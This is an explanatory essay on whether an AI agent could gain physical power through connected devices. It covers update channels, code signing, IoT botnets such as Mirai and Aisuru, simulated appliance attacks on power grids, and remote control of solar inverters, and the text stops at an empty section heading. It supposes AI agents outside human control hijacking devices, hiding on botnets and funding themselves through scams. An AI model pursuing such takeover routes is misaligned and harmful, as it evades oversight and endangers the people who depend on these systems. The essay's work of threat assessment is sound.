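# Could an AI agent gain physical power through connected devices? Over-the-air updates, IoT botnets and industrial intrusions

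## Connected devices, update channels and the takeover question

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools, with little human direction. It runs on servers and has no body, so it can act on the physical world only through people or through machines that already take instructions over a network. For example, cars download new braking software while parked, owners start a washing machine from a phone, and utility staff open and close switches from a control room miles away. What could an AI agent move, stop or break through such devices, and how much would that change?

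Actuation is the engineering term for turning a digital command into a physical effect, such as opening a valve, braking a car or swinging a robot arm. Physical leverage is the ability to move, stop or threaten physical things in a way that changes what people can do. Making a light bulb blink is actuation but not leverage, because it doesn't change what anyone can do.

IoT Analytics, a market research firm, put the number of Internet of Things (IoT) devices, meaning everyday devices with a network connection, at 21.1 billion at the end of 2025. That was 13 percent more than a year before, and businesses accounted for 45 percent of the connections. The total is a poor measure of how much physical power an AI agent could gain, because it counts a thermometer and a truck equally. A device's hardware limits what software can make it do. New software can make a robot vacuum cleaner drive in circles,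 but it cannot make it lift a chair. In heavier equipment, a fuse or a pressure-relief valve often keeps the machine below what it could otherwise do, and software cannot change that limit.

Writers disagree on whether connected devices matter for AI takeover, in which AI systems irreversibly gain control over humanity against its wishes. The Cold Takes blog essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* counts remotely operated robots among the ways AIs without bodies could act physically, while sceptics give connected devices little weight. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) fear a "systemic vulnerability" in future robots, but think existing security practices could reduce the risk if makers apply them properly.

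### Three kinds of access

An intruder can hijack devices one by one, and a large set of hijacked devices that one operator controls is called a botnet. The operator's software breaks into cameras, routers and similar devices over the internet, without help from their manufacturers. It can repeat the attack with little extra effort because factories make thousands of identical units with identical flaws. The operator mostly gains many small computers with internet connections, which are usually used to flood a website or network with traffic until it stops working (a denial-of-service attack).

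A second kind of access is through the maker. Most makers of connected products keep a central channel to their fleet, meaning all the devices of one kind that a single maker or operator can reach remotely. They use it to send ordinary commands and over-the-air (OTA) updates, which are new software delivered through a network. *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021), an informational document from the body that writes the internet's technical standards, describes owners as dealing with their devices indirectly, through the company that operates the fleet. When an owner taps a button on a phone, the command goes to the company's server, which passes it to the device. So the company can unlock a door or start a charger without installing anything new, and anyone who gained the company's authority over that server could do the same.

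Factories, power stations and waterworks run on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that control physical processes. The main device is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that switches pumps, valves, motors and similar equipment. Someone inside such a network reaches only one site, or a handful of sites belonging to one utility. The machinery is heavy, and its setup is specific to each site. The third pump in one waterworks has a different job from the third pump in the next, so knowledge of one plant doesn't transfer well to another.

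A botnet can spread across many devices that exert almost no physical force, while an intrusion at an industrial plant reaches a few machines that can exert a great deal. A manufacturer's update channel could in principle offer both wide reach and strong force, since a car company may reach a very large number of vehicles, each with an engine and brakes. It therefore matters how an update normally gets from a developer to a device, and what could stop a bad one.

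### How an update reaches a device

Moran and colleagues describe an update process that starts with the author, the firm or team that writes a device's firmware (its built-in software). The author compiles the firmware into a single file, the image, and attaches a manifest, a short description that gives the image's author, the device models it fits, its place in the sequence of versions and where to fetch it. A digital signature covers the manifest, so nobody can alter it unnoticed.

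For security reasons, the architecture does not allow authors to load images onto the distribution server or start an update themselves. They give the files to the device operator, who runs the fleet from day to day and decides whether and when to deploy them. Sometimes the author and the operator are departments of one company, and then the separation is only as good as the company's internal controls.

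Once the operator releases the update, a tracking system notifies the devices, or the devices check for new versions at intervals. Each device reads the manifest, checks the signature using a public key the maker stored on the device, and confirms that the update is meant for its model and is newer than the software now running. If these checks pass, it fetches the image, checks it against the manifest and stores it. The device then restarts, and the bootloader, a small program that runs first and chooses what to start, verifies the image again. If the image passes, the device starts the new version and reports back so that the operator can see which devices have the update.

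IoT devices often install updates without anyone's involvement. Many have no screen, and Moran and colleagues regard unattended updating as essential, since a security fix that waits for millions of owners to press a button will arrive late or never. They also acknowledge the risk, describing an update as "essentially authorized remote code execution", meaning that one party runs its own program on another party's machine from a distance. Intruders work hard to gain this ability, which the manufacturer has by design.

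Vermeer and colleagues warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". This is a fair account of the mechanism, but it omits several conditions. The update has to carry a valid signature, someone with authority over the fleet has to release it, and the robot's hardware has to be capable of the harm. The paper's scenarios are hypothetical and concern what future machines might allow.

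### What code signing, staged rollout and rollback protect against

Code signing is a cryptographic check that lets a device accept only software approved by the holder of a secret key. The maker signs each update with the secret key, and the device checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. This is a strong defence against outsiders, because a device that performs the check correctly will reject any update that is counterfeit or was altered in transit.

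Signature checking does not stop a harmful update that has a valid signature. The key holder may sign a faulty program by mistake, or an intruder may have tampered with the program before it was signed. Uptane, a public standard for updating vehicles, excludes from its scope both malware inside a trusted package and break-ins at the systems where developers build their software, and points to other tools for those problems. It is designed to limit the damage from a stolen key. One repository holds the software images and another decides which vehicle should install which image, each with its own signatures. The aim is to force an attacker to compromise at least two parts of the system. Moran and colleagues describe a simpler version for critical infrastructure, in which a device can reject any update that lacks the signatures of both the software's author and the operator.

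Signing also controls only which software a device will run, so the commands that software already obeys, such as lock, unlock, heat or stop, need separate protection.

Staged rollout limits the damage from accidental faults by sending an update to a small share of a fleet first, so that faults show before all devices have it. CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, writing with the FBI and the Australian Cyber Security Centre, recommends releasing a new version to the maker's own staff first where practical, then to a limited group of customers, and then more widely as confidence grows. It adds that teams may need an automatic breaker, equivalent to an emergency stop button, to halt a release that goes wrong. If the first stage covers 1 percent of a million cars, a fault that shows at once disables at most 10,000 of them, provided that someone is monitoring the rollout and stops it at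 that stage.

Much depends on that proviso, because a fault that takes months to appear will pass through every stage. Urgent security fixes create pressure to go faster, and CISA lets manufacturers set the pace according to their own and their customers' tolerance for risk. Staging is also a policy set by whoever runs the update system, whereas each device checks signatures itself. Staging therefore protects well against an operator's careless mistake but rather poorly against an attacker who has taken over the operator's role.

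Rollback means returning to an earlier version that worked. A device can keep its old image beside the new one and use it if the new one fails to start, or it can keep a minimal recovery program that only fetches a sound version. Moran and colleagues note that these are the only two approaches, since the device must either select other valid firmware or obtain some. Because old versions contain old flaws, a device must refuse an outdated version that somebody else offers it, even though it must be able to return to an earlier version after a failure. The device uses the version number in the manifest to identify the outdated versions it should refuse.

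Some of this is law for road vehicles. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), the Spanish text of a United Nations regulation on vehicle software, requires makers to protect the authenticity of updates and to show that they can tell the user about an update before it runs. If an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. It may start an update only if it has enough power to finish it and, if necessary, restore the previous version. If updating while driving might be unsafe, the maker must ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle during the update. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guidance page from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, gives the dates for the European Union. The rules have applied to all new types of mass-produced car since July 2024. Since July 2026 they have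 also applied to new complete cars of existing types if the maker uses updates to alter approved characteristics after registration. Older cars may lack these functions.

The duty to restore the old version applies when an update fails or is interrupted. If an update installs correctly but then makes the car behave badly, that duty does not apply, and recovery depends on someone noticing the problem and on the maker still having a working channel to send a correction. CISA warns that updates need extra care in planning when automatic rollback is impossible. If the bad update has cut the device off from the network, a technician may have to visit it.

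### Five questions for every case

Public cases range from crashed household gadgets to intrusions at power companies. Five questions give a better basis for ranking them than the number of devices, the usual basis in headlines.

1. How many devices did the event reach? The count should cover the devices that somebody actually took over or that actually failed, which may be far fewer than the maker has sold.
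2. What force could those devices exert? A motor, a heater or a large electrical load counts for much more than a lens and a radio.
3. Did anyone direct the devices, or did the devices only stop?
4. How long did the effect last? The time during which an intruder had access and the time during which people felt the consequences can differ widely.
5. How did people recover? A remote correction may take hours and a replacement part weeks. Some operators have a manual fallback, which means running equipment by hand or local controls when its computers cannot be trusted.

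The third question distinguishes directed control, which means making a device do a chosen thing for as long as needed, from merely stopping or breaking the device. Uptane ranks attackers' goals by severity, placing control of a vehicle's computers above making them fail, and both above blocking updates or reading their contents. Vermeer and colleagues draw the same distinction in their scenarios, where disabled cars cause traffic jams and cars under an attacker's control cause collisions.

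Stopping a machine is usually much easier than controlling it. A pump's controller can crash in many ways, and nearly all of them halt the pump. To run the pump at a chosen rate for a week, an intruder needs a working controller, some knowledge of what the pump is connected to and, unless the instructions are already on the device, a link that stays open. Staff may also notice a change in the water level and switch off the power. But a broken device stays broken after the intruder has gone, so disabling a machine can have a longer effect than controlling it. The effect can also be serious, since an intruder who keeps a fleet of ambulances from starting has physical leverage even without being able to steer them.

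Suppose someone hijacks 600,000 security cameras, about as many devices as were in Mirai, the best-known botnet of household devices. The case scores very high on reach but almost nothing on force, since a camera can at most turn on its mount, switch on a lamp or make a noise. The hijacker has directed control, but mainly over the cameras' internet traffic. That control may last a long time, because a hijacked camera can keep showing its owner a normal picture. Any one household can recover easily by unplugging its camera, but recovery across the whole botnet is slow because each owner has to discover the problem. The traffic could still knock an important website offline, and if a hospital or railway depended on that site, physical consequences might follow. Their size would depend far more on how well the hospital or railway could operate without the site than on the cameras.

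## Mirai and later botnets of household devices

Mirai was malicious software that spread through household devices in 2016 and turned them into a botnet. Three Americans created it. Paras Jha and Dalton Norman were 21 and Josiah White was 20 when they pleaded guilty in December 2017, according to the U.S. Justice Department. In *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, Bursztein traces many of the attacks to feuds around online games such as Minecraft, and thinks these feuds are probably why Mirai existed. The three later helped the FBI, and a judge sentenced each of them to five years' probation, 2,500 hours of community service and $127,000 in restitution, according to the Justice Department.

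They did not need rare skills. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017), the main study of the case, blames manufacturers for neglecting basic precautions. Manufacturers had given whole product lines the same username and password, and the devices accepted logins from anywhere on the internet. Owners had little reason to change the password of a machine without a screen. Mirai tried common factory passwords and copied itself onto devices where one worked, so a novice could take over a camera without finding a flaw in it or understanding how it worked. Mirai had infected about 64,500 devices within 20 hours.

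On 30 September 2016, Mirai's author published the code on a hacking forum, and rivals soon ran their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers that shared no equipment. Mirai was therefore a family of competing botnets, and probably no single operator ever controlled all 600,000 devices in the headline figure.

### How researchers counted the devices

Devices infected with Mirai probed random internet addresses for new victims. The researchers monitored a block of 4.7 million addresses and recognised Mirai's probes by a quirk in its code. Between July 2016 and February 2017 they recorded 116.2 billion of these probes reaching the block, from 55.4 million addresses.

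There were fewer infected devices than the 55 million addresses, because internet providers reassign addresses and one camera can appear under many. Antonakakis and colleagues counted the devices that were actively searching at the start of each hour. By this measure, Mirai held 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September 2016. It peaked briefly at 600,000 in late November, after the attacks that made it famous, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February.

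The researchers also set up decoy devices to collect copies of the software, and ran a program that posed as an infected device and logged the operators' orders. After removing duplicates, they counted 15,194 attacks on 5,046 victims. To learn what kinds of device Mirai had infected, they compared the infected devices' addresses with routine scans of the internet. They could identify the device behind fewer than a third of the scan responses, and most of those were security cameras, digital video recorders and home routers.

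Routers and video recorders can move even less than cameras, so Mirai's operators could use the devices to send traffic but had almost no way to move anything. Robot vacuums and appliances that draw heavy current can have greater physical effects than the devices common in Mirai. Hackers have driven some robot vacuums around homes, and researchers have used heavy-current appliances in simulated attacks on power grids.

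### The attacks on Krebs, OVH and Dyn

The journalist Brian Krebs exposes cybercriminals on the blog Krebs on Security, and they often retaliate. On 21 September 2016, Mirai hit the blog with 623 gigabits of data per second, 35 times the average attack on it since 2012. The company Akamai then stopped protecting the blog, and Krebs moved it to Google's Project Shield service.

The French hosting company OVH was attacked in the same week and reported a peak of about 1 terabit (1,000 gigabits) per second from 145,000 devices. That is roughly 7 megabits per second from each device, about the rate of one high-definition video stream. Bursztein notes that this volume is well above what the research team saw in other Mirai attacks. OVH did not take part in the study, so the figure comes from the company's own measurements.

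Dyn ran part of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. When Mirai flooded its servers on 21 October, many people could not reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit or Twitter, although nobody had attacked those sites. The Mirai study gives no traffic volume for this attack. Dyn supplied a sample of 107,464 attacking addresses, and the researchers had seen 71 percent of them searching for victims. The unmatched addresses suggest that other machines may have joined in. Cloudflare, which filters attack traffic for websites, says in its overview *Famous DDoS attacks* that Dyn resolved the attack within a day.

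The operator was probably targeting PlayStation's servers, some of which depended on Dyn, and other gaming services. If so, Mirai's most visible effect was unintended. The attack shows that a weak botnet can cause widespread disruption when many businesses share one supplier, but that its operator may not foresee which services will fail.

Another accident came in November, when about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers lost their connections. A faulty version of Mirai crashed their routers while trying to infect them. Daniel Kaye, who wrote that version, told a German court that he had wanted to control the routers quietly and never meant them to stop working. Deutsche Telekom could send new software to the routers automatically, and it repaired them rather quickly.

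### Aisuru, Kimwolf and BadBox 2.0

The largest recent botnets hold several times as many devices as Mirai did. Aisuru appeared in late 2024 and gave rise to Kimwolf in October 2025 (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). Aisuru consisted mainly of routers, cameras and video recorders. Kimwolf took over more than 2 million Android devices, most of them off-brand televisions and streaming boxes, according to The Hacker News (2026). It could also infect devices that a home router normally shields from the internet.

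Estimates of these botnets' sizes vary widely, so any ranking by size is approximate. In *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, Yoachimik and Pacheco (2025) put Aisuru at 1 to 4 million devices, while Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (December 2025) gives about 500,000.

The volume of an attack is easier to measure, because the defender sees the traffic arrive. Aisuru reached 29.7 terabits per second in the autumn of 2025. The record in Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* is 31.4 terabits per second, about 50 times the volume of the attack on Krebs. Cloudflare's systems automatically blocked the record attack, which lasted 35 seconds.

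Such growth depends on the speed of the devices' connections as well as their number. Mirai's devices were concentrated in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam, often on slow connections. KrebsOnSecurity reported that by October 2025 Aisuru drew most of its traffic from customers of American providers such as AT&T, Comcast and Verizon. Cloudflare calculates that about 56,000 typical American home connections could together produce 12 terabits per second. Aisuru's outgoing attack traffic was so heavy that it disrupted service at American providers that were not targets.

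Yoachimik and Pacheco warn that anyone could rent part of Aisuru for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars and impair a country's access to essential services. Their employer, Cloudflare, sells protection against such attacks, but the warning is still somewhat persuasive because many hospitals and local internet providers lack defences on Cloudflare's scale. However, cutting a connection for minutes or hours gives an attacker limited leverage, since staff can carry on with whatever works offline.

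Botnet operators also sell services other than flooding. In October 2025 KrebsOnSecurity reported that Aisuru's operators had begun renting out hundreds of thousands of devices as proxies, which relay a customer's traffic so that it seems to come from an ordinary household. Some of the demand came from companies collecting web data for AI projects. Spies also disguise their traffic this way. Ahmed (2026), in *US Disrupts Global Botnet Used by China-Linked QTFY Hackers*, reports that the QTFY hackers used household devices to conceal attacks on American government agencies and critical infrastructure. Any physical effect would have had to come from the systems under attack, not from the household devices.

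The BadBox 2.0 botnet consisted mostly of cheap Android streaming boxes, tablets and projectors. Many were infected before they reached the shop, so a better password would not have protected their owners. Google sued the operators in July 2025 and put the number of infected devices at more than 10 million. The operators used them largely for advertising fraud, loading or clicking on advertisements that no person saw.

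### Police and company takedowns

Investigators usually go after the servers that send a botnet its orders rather than clean millions of devices one by one, because a device that receives no orders does not attack. On 19 March 2026, American authorities seized internet domains and servers belonging to Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets, JackSkid and Mossad, while Canadian and German police acted against the suspected operators. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), the four botnets had together hijacked more than 3 million devices, and Aisuru alone had issued over 200,000 attack orders. Some victims reported losses of tens of thousands of dollars.

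The Kimwolf suspects were about as young as Mirai's creators. In May Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old from Ottawa, whom they suspect of building and running the botnet. Sources had told KrebsOnSecurity that the other prime suspect was a 15-year-old in Germany. If the allegations are true, a handful of people, at least one of them a teenager, controlled a botnet larger than Mirai ever was. An AI agent that could do the same work would have an ability that some humans already have.

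Companies have acted against proxy networks, sometimes together with police. In January 2026, Google disrupted IPIDEA, a Chinese proxy company, and Cloudflare helped by interfering with the domains that directed its devices. In July, almost ten years after the original Mirai, the FBI and Google took down another proxy network, NetNut. *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) connects NetNut with variants of Mirai.

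The effect of the March operation is unclear. Cloudflare counted 251 attacks above 1 terabit per second between July and September 2026, down from 805 in the previous quarter, and suggests that the takedown may be one reason. The timing fits that explanation poorly, because the number rose sixfold in the three months after the servers went down and fell only later. Cloudflare (2026) reports 935 such attacks for the first half of the year, which leaves only 130 for January to March. A second operation, in which 21 countries pursued the customers and websites of attack-for-hire services, may have contributed to the fall. New botnets keep appearing because the vulnerable devices are still in people's homes and anyone can infect them again.

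Even so, a botnet's operator needs an open link to the devices, which is a weakness if the aim is lasting control. Aisuru's designers made that link harder to cut by letting the devices look up new control servers, but the authorities still disrupted the botnet about a year and a half after it appeared.

### Could a botnet run an AI model?

A botnet might also give an AI agent computers to run on that nobody could easily switch off. Antonakakis and colleagues thought criminals might one day use the computing power of hijacked storage devices to mine bitcoin. Running a large AI model is harder than mining bitcoin because the computers have to work on each step together.

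DeepSeek-V3, an open model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. At one byte each, they fill about 671 gigabytes. A cheap streaming box typically has 1 to 4 gigabytes of memory, and its own software needs part of that. If each box could spare 1 gigabyte, holding one copy of the model would take about 670 boxes. Many of the cameras and routers in Mirai had far less memory, often well under a gigabyte.

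By this arithmetic, Kimwolf's 2 million boxes would have had enough memory for almost 3,000 copies. The delay between boxes is a bigger obstacle. DeepSeek-V3 works through 61 layers of calculation, one after another, for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. A single layer is too large for one box, so data would have to cross the internet at least once per layer. At 50 milliseconds a crossing, one token would take about three seconds and a 500-token page about 25 minutes. Transfers between machines inside a data centre take a tiny fraction of that time.

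The boxes are also slow. A common four-core processor in such a box can perform perhaps 50 billion calculations a second at most, so 2 million boxes would have a theoretical maximum of 100 quadrillion, about the same as 100 Nvidia H100 chips. The company xAI opened a data centre with 100,000 H100s in 2024. This comparison overstates the botnet's power, since it ignores the time that boxes would spend waiting for one another.

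Devices also drop out of botnets. In September 2025, Cloudflare found that 74 percent of the addresses attacking from Aisuru were active for two days or less. Part of this turnover was only internet providers reassigning addresses, and the botnet became steadier in October. A flood of traffic hardly weakens when one camera goes offline, but a model split across 670 boxes stalls if one box disappears and no other holds the same piece.

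The best evidence that a botnet could run a large AI model comes from a project that used volunteers' computers. In *Petals*, Borzunov and colleagues (2022) split a model of 176 billion parameters among computers connected over the internet and produced about one token per second. But those computers had graphics cards with many times the memory and speed of a streaming box, and their owners wanted the project to succeed. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in 2024 by the AI evaluation organisation METR, assumes that AI agents outside human control would earn money, for example through online scams, and spend it on computing power. That seems more plausible than running a model on hacked televisions, though a botnet could be one source of the money.

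Botnets sometimes include more powerful machines than household devices, however, and Aisuru included rented servers in public clouds. Small models also keep improving, and one with about a billion parameters can already run on a single box, where it could do simple, repetitive work without waiting for other machines. An agent could use many such models, but it couldn't hide a frontier model on the botnet. At present, a botnet is more useful to an AI agent for disguise and income than for computing power.

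### Laws on device security

Most of the remedies researchers proposed after Mirai were basic. Bursztein wanted device makers to stop using default passwords, limit repeated login attempts and install security fixes automatically. Antonakakis and colleagues added that devices should refuse connections from the wider internet unless they need them, and warned about products that stay in use after their makers stop supporting them.

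Since 29 April 2024, Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has banned universal default and easily guessable passwords on consumer devices that can connect to a network. Manufacturers must also provide a contact for reporting security flaws and state how long they will supply security updates. They can choose any period, however short, as long as they disclose it. Fines can reach £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

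The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further, but most of it does not apply yet. Since 11 September 2026 makers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. From 11 December 2027 new products with digital elements must be secure by default, and makers must deal with flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years.

The United States has relied on narrower measures. A 2020 federal law sets security standards for the connected devices that government agencies buy. Since the same year, California has required connected devices to have reasonable security features. If people can log in to a device from outside the local network, it must have a unique password or make the user change the password at first use. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission approved the Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for secure consumer devices.

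These laws should make it harder to repeat Mirai with new products from established brands. They will probably do less against unbranded streaming boxes that leave the factory infected and are sold through online marketplaces, because their makers may be hard to identify and even harder to fine. Old devices are also a problem, because the European security requirements generally do not cover products sold before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them, and a router or camera can easily stay in use for ten years.

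## Appliances, solar inverters and the power grid

The main published argument that household devices could together have large physical effects is based on their combined demand for electricity. Water heaters and air conditioners draw far more current than cameras or routers. One hijacked heater makes no difference to the grid, but if a great many heaters and air conditioners switched on together, every power station in the region would have to increase its output at once.

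### Why supply and demand must match

Grids store relatively little electricity, so power stations have to produce it at nearly the moment customers use it. Most large generators are heavy machines that spin in step with one another. Their speed sets the frequency of the current, which is 60 cycles per second in North America and 50 in most of the world. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, the extra energy comes from the generators' motion, which slows them down. If demand suddenly drops, they speed up.

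Operators forecast demand for each hour from the weather and past consumption, and automatic controls correct for forecast errors. The controls first raise or lower the output of the running generators, then bring in reserves to restore the normal frequency. Running at the wrong speed can damage a generator, so a protective switch disconnects it if the frequency drifts too far. This protects the generator but shifts its load to the others, and if enough of them disconnect, there is a blackout.

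Power lines can fail in a similar way. Electricity divides among the lines according to the laws of physics, so operators can't send it down a chosen line. When a line carries too much, its switch disconnects it, and the current moves to other lines, which may then overload too. Engineers call this a cascading failure. To guard against both dangers, operators run transmission grids to the N-1 standard, which requires the grid to keep working after losing any single component, such as a generator, a line or a transformer.

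### The 2018 study of appliance botnets

Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) argued in *BlackIoT* that insecure appliances undermine an assumption grid operators rely on, which is that customers as a group will use electricity much as they did before in similar weather and at similar hours. Someone who controlled many air conditioners, heaters and ovens could make demand quite different from what operators expect. The attacker also wouldn't have to break into the utility's own control systems, which are much better protected than its customers' appliances. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Electrical Engineering*, Mirai gave the three Princeton engineers the idea.

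Simulations of five variations of the attack produced three kinds of result. In the first, a sudden change in demand pushes the frequency out of its safe range and generators disconnect. In the second, the frequency holds but the new pattern of demand overloads power lines and starts a cascade of failures. In the third, there is no outage, but the operator has to buy expensive reserve power to meet the unexpected demand. This raises the cost of running the grid and benefits whichever utility owns the reserve generators.

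Soltan and colleagues tested the frequency effects on a very small model of the grid in western North America, and the line failures on a model of the Polish grid at its summer 2008 peak. They concluded that the attacks could cause local outages and, in the worst cases, large-scale blackouts. In the Polish model, a small rise in demand started a cascade that cut off most customers.

The study assumes that the attacker already controls enough appliances in the right region and can switch them together. It shows what such a botnet might do, but not that anyone could assemble one. Mirai, for instance, consisted mostly of devices that draw little power. But a smart thermostat switches a heater or air conditioner, so a botnet of thermostats could control far more power than the thermostats themselves use. The simulated attacker also doesn't need to know how the grid operates, which makes the result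 more worrying if it is right.

### The 2019 reply

A year later, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, added the grid's protective systems and found a far smaller effect. They simulated a real regional grid in North America, using a model with more than 5,000 nodes and software that the power industry uses. The earlier study had simulated the first moments of an attack and its later effects separately, on different grids. Huang and colleagues linked the two stages, so that each protective action changed the conditions for the next.

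The protection that mattered most was under-frequency load shedding. If the frequency falls too low, automatic switches cut off blocks of customers that grid operators chose in advance, sparing hospitals and other critical users. This reduces demand, so the generators recover their speed and their own protective switches don't disconnect them. A simulation that omits load shedding can show a total blackout where a real grid would have cut off only some neighbourhoods. Load shedding also disconnects some of the appliances the attacker controls, which weakens any further attack.

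The new model also included the delays built into the switches on power lines. A real switch disconnects a severely overloaded line quickly but waits longer when the overload is slight, which gives the grid time to adjust. Simulations that remove every overloaded line at once therefore exaggerate the cascade.

An attack as strong as the one that had crippled the Polish model required no protective response. A much stronger attack triggered load shedding, after which the frequency settled. The strongest attacks disconnected some generators or split the grid into islands that ran separately, leaving it more vulnerable to the next fault. None of the simulations ended in a system-wide blackout, which Huang and colleagues think would be very hard to cause this way. Utilities can recover from local outages more easily than from a system-wide blackout, because restarting a whole grid takes days.

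Huang and colleagues were surprised by the Polish result and inferred that the Polish model did not meet the N-1 standard even before the attack began. A grid that meets this standard has to survive the sudden loss of a large power station. Texas, for example, holds enough reserves to cover the simultaneous loss of two nuclear units, a larger shock than the small attack in the 2018 paper. If they are right, the 2018 result was due more to the fragility of that model than to the power of the appliances.

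The reply's main assumption is that protective equipment works. Some real blackouts began when operators believed they met the N-1 standard but a misconfigured device failed to act. The simulations also spread the hijacked appliances evenly across the grid and covered only a short period after each attack. The load-shedding settings imitated those in Texas. Other grids may shed less load, though the largest ones have more spinning machinery to slow any change.

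### What later studies add

Later work gives more support to the 2018 paper's claim that appliances are a neglected weakness than to its claim about blackouts. *Cybersecurity Threats to Power Grid Operations from the Demand-Side Response Ecosystem*, a 2023 review, notes that researchers have studied attacks on utilities' control systems for years and that binding rules now cover those systems. Customers' appliances have received much less attention, and most of the early research on them concerned privacy and household bills.

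*Integrated Cyber-Physical Resiliency for Power Grids under IoT-Enabled Dynamic Botnet Attacks* (2024) calls the possible outcomes severe, but its examples are load shedding and the disconnection of generators, both of which Huang and colleagues also found. The paper recommends strengthening the appliances and the grid together, since better passwords and software fixes would reduce the number of appliances an attacker could use.

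An attacker who knows more about the grid might do more damage. *Protecting the Grid against IoT Botnets of High-Wattage Devices* (2018) describes a study by Dvorkin and Sang in which an attacker with complete knowledge of the grid trips circuit breakers in a distribution network, the local part of the grid that supplies homes. An AI agent might be good at gathering such knowledge, but a failure in a distribution network usually affects only a small area.

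All of these results come from simulations. The intruders who caused the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016 went through the power companies' own systems, not household appliances. The 2018 paper identified the problem, but the 2019 paper gives a more convincing estimate of the likely damage because it models how a grid reacts. Together they suggest that an AI agent with an enormous appliance botnet could cut off some customers and strain the grid, but could not control how it runs. Cutting off power would still give the agent physical leverage, since people who lose their heating in winter have fewer choices.

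Huang and colleagues also describe a route that needs no botnet. Utilities pay large customers to use less electricity when demand is high, and often make the request by telephone. As these programmes extend to households and become automatic, the companies that run them gain remote control of many appliances. Anyone who acquired such a company's authority could control them too. This kind of central control already exists for household solar equipment, and two manufacturers' fleets show what it can do.

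### Enphase in Hawaii

Solar panels produce direct current, and an inverter converts it into the alternating current that homes and grids use. The inverter also monitors the grid and controls when the panels disconnect from it. Early safety standards required inverters to shut down at the first sign of abnormal voltage or frequency. That made sense while solar power was rare, but on a grid with many panels, a brief disturbance could cut off a large part of the supply when it was most needed.

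The American company Enphase makes microinverters, small units that each serve a single solar panel. In 2015 it worked with the utility Hawaiian Electric to remotely change the settings of about 800,000 microinverters on Oahu so that they would keep running through short grid disturbances. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In One Day, 800,000 Microinverters Remotely Retrofitted on Oahu*, the work took one day. The units accounted for roughly 60 percent of the island's distributed solar capacity and could deliver up to 140 megawatts, almost as much as the state's largest conventional power station.

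Enphase could send the new settings remotely because its servers already exchanged data with every unit every five minutes, so nobody had to visit a roof. The company said the remote upgrade saved tens of millions of dollars in potential costs. The change probably also made the supply more reliable, since a fallen tree or a lightning strike can easily disturb an island grid.

This is a clear case of directed control over heavy equipment, because Enphase chose how a large share of an island's solar supply would behave. The new settings would stay in place until someone changed them. Enphase had the utility's cooperation and a useful purpose, but the same channel would carry a harmful setting just as quickly. Making the change in one day also leaves little time for a staged rollout, unless the company tests the settings on a smaller group of inverters first.

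California wanted inverters that could also regulate voltage on local lines, but the hardware in Enphase's installed units could not do this. The company planned to add the function to its next generation.

### The Deye lockout

In November 2024, some American owners of solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye found that the units had stopped and were displaying an error message. Another brand, Sol-Ark, sold Deye hardware in the United States. The consumer-run Rossmann Group wiki says that Deye had an exclusive agreement with an American distributor and deliberately disabled internet-connected units that it believed had entered the country outside that agreement. Some owners had apparently bought theirs legally.

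Deye disputed this, saying in heise online's *Photovoltaics* that only "a few inverters" showed a message, all in the United States, and that it had not remotely controlled or affected them. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reports a wider problem and says that only inverters without an internet connection would keep working. The number of affected units and the cause are both uncertain. Either a direct command from the maker or an automatic check already in the software could explain the failures.

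Under either explanation, the maker has a great deal of power over equipment it has already sold. Owners could not get their inverters working again just by restarting them, and the message told them to contact their dealer. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions and offered to sell owners new, equivalent inverters at a reduced price until the end of the year.

Deye's customers lost a source of electricity, though many homes with solar panels can still draw power from the grid. As far as anyone has reported, too few inverters failed to disrupt the grid. A similar fault in all of a manufacturer's inverters could have a much greater effect, especially if they all stopped at once. Grid operators prepare for the loss of one large power station, but a leading manufacturer's inverters may together supply much more power than that.

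### Suspicions about Chinese inverters

This possibility worries governments because a few Chinese companies dominate the market. PV Tech's *‘Rogue’ devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe* cites an estimate by the analysts Wood Mackenzie that Huawei and Sungrow together held over half of the global market in 2023. The article followed a Reuters report in May 2025 that American experts had found undocumented communication devices inside some Chinese inverters. Such a device might let someone reach the inverter through a connection that the owner doesn't know about and the owner's network defences don't monitor.

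Reuters's sources did not name the makers or say how many units they had found the devices in, so it remains unproven how common the devices were and what they were for. An undocumented part could be a deliberate back door or a standard component that the maker left out of its documents. The report did not establish that anyone had used the devices to disturb a grid.

Even without secret hardware, the ordinary update channel can give a maker the ability that officials fear. Abnett, Twidale and Chestney reported in June 2026, in *EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears*, that European officials are concerned partly because inverters can receive software updates remotely. This concern is much better founded than the one about hidden radios, because the Enphase case proves that the ability exists. Officials have not shown publicly that a Chinese maker intends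 to misuse this ability or that Beijing has ordered one to.

### The restrictions of 2026

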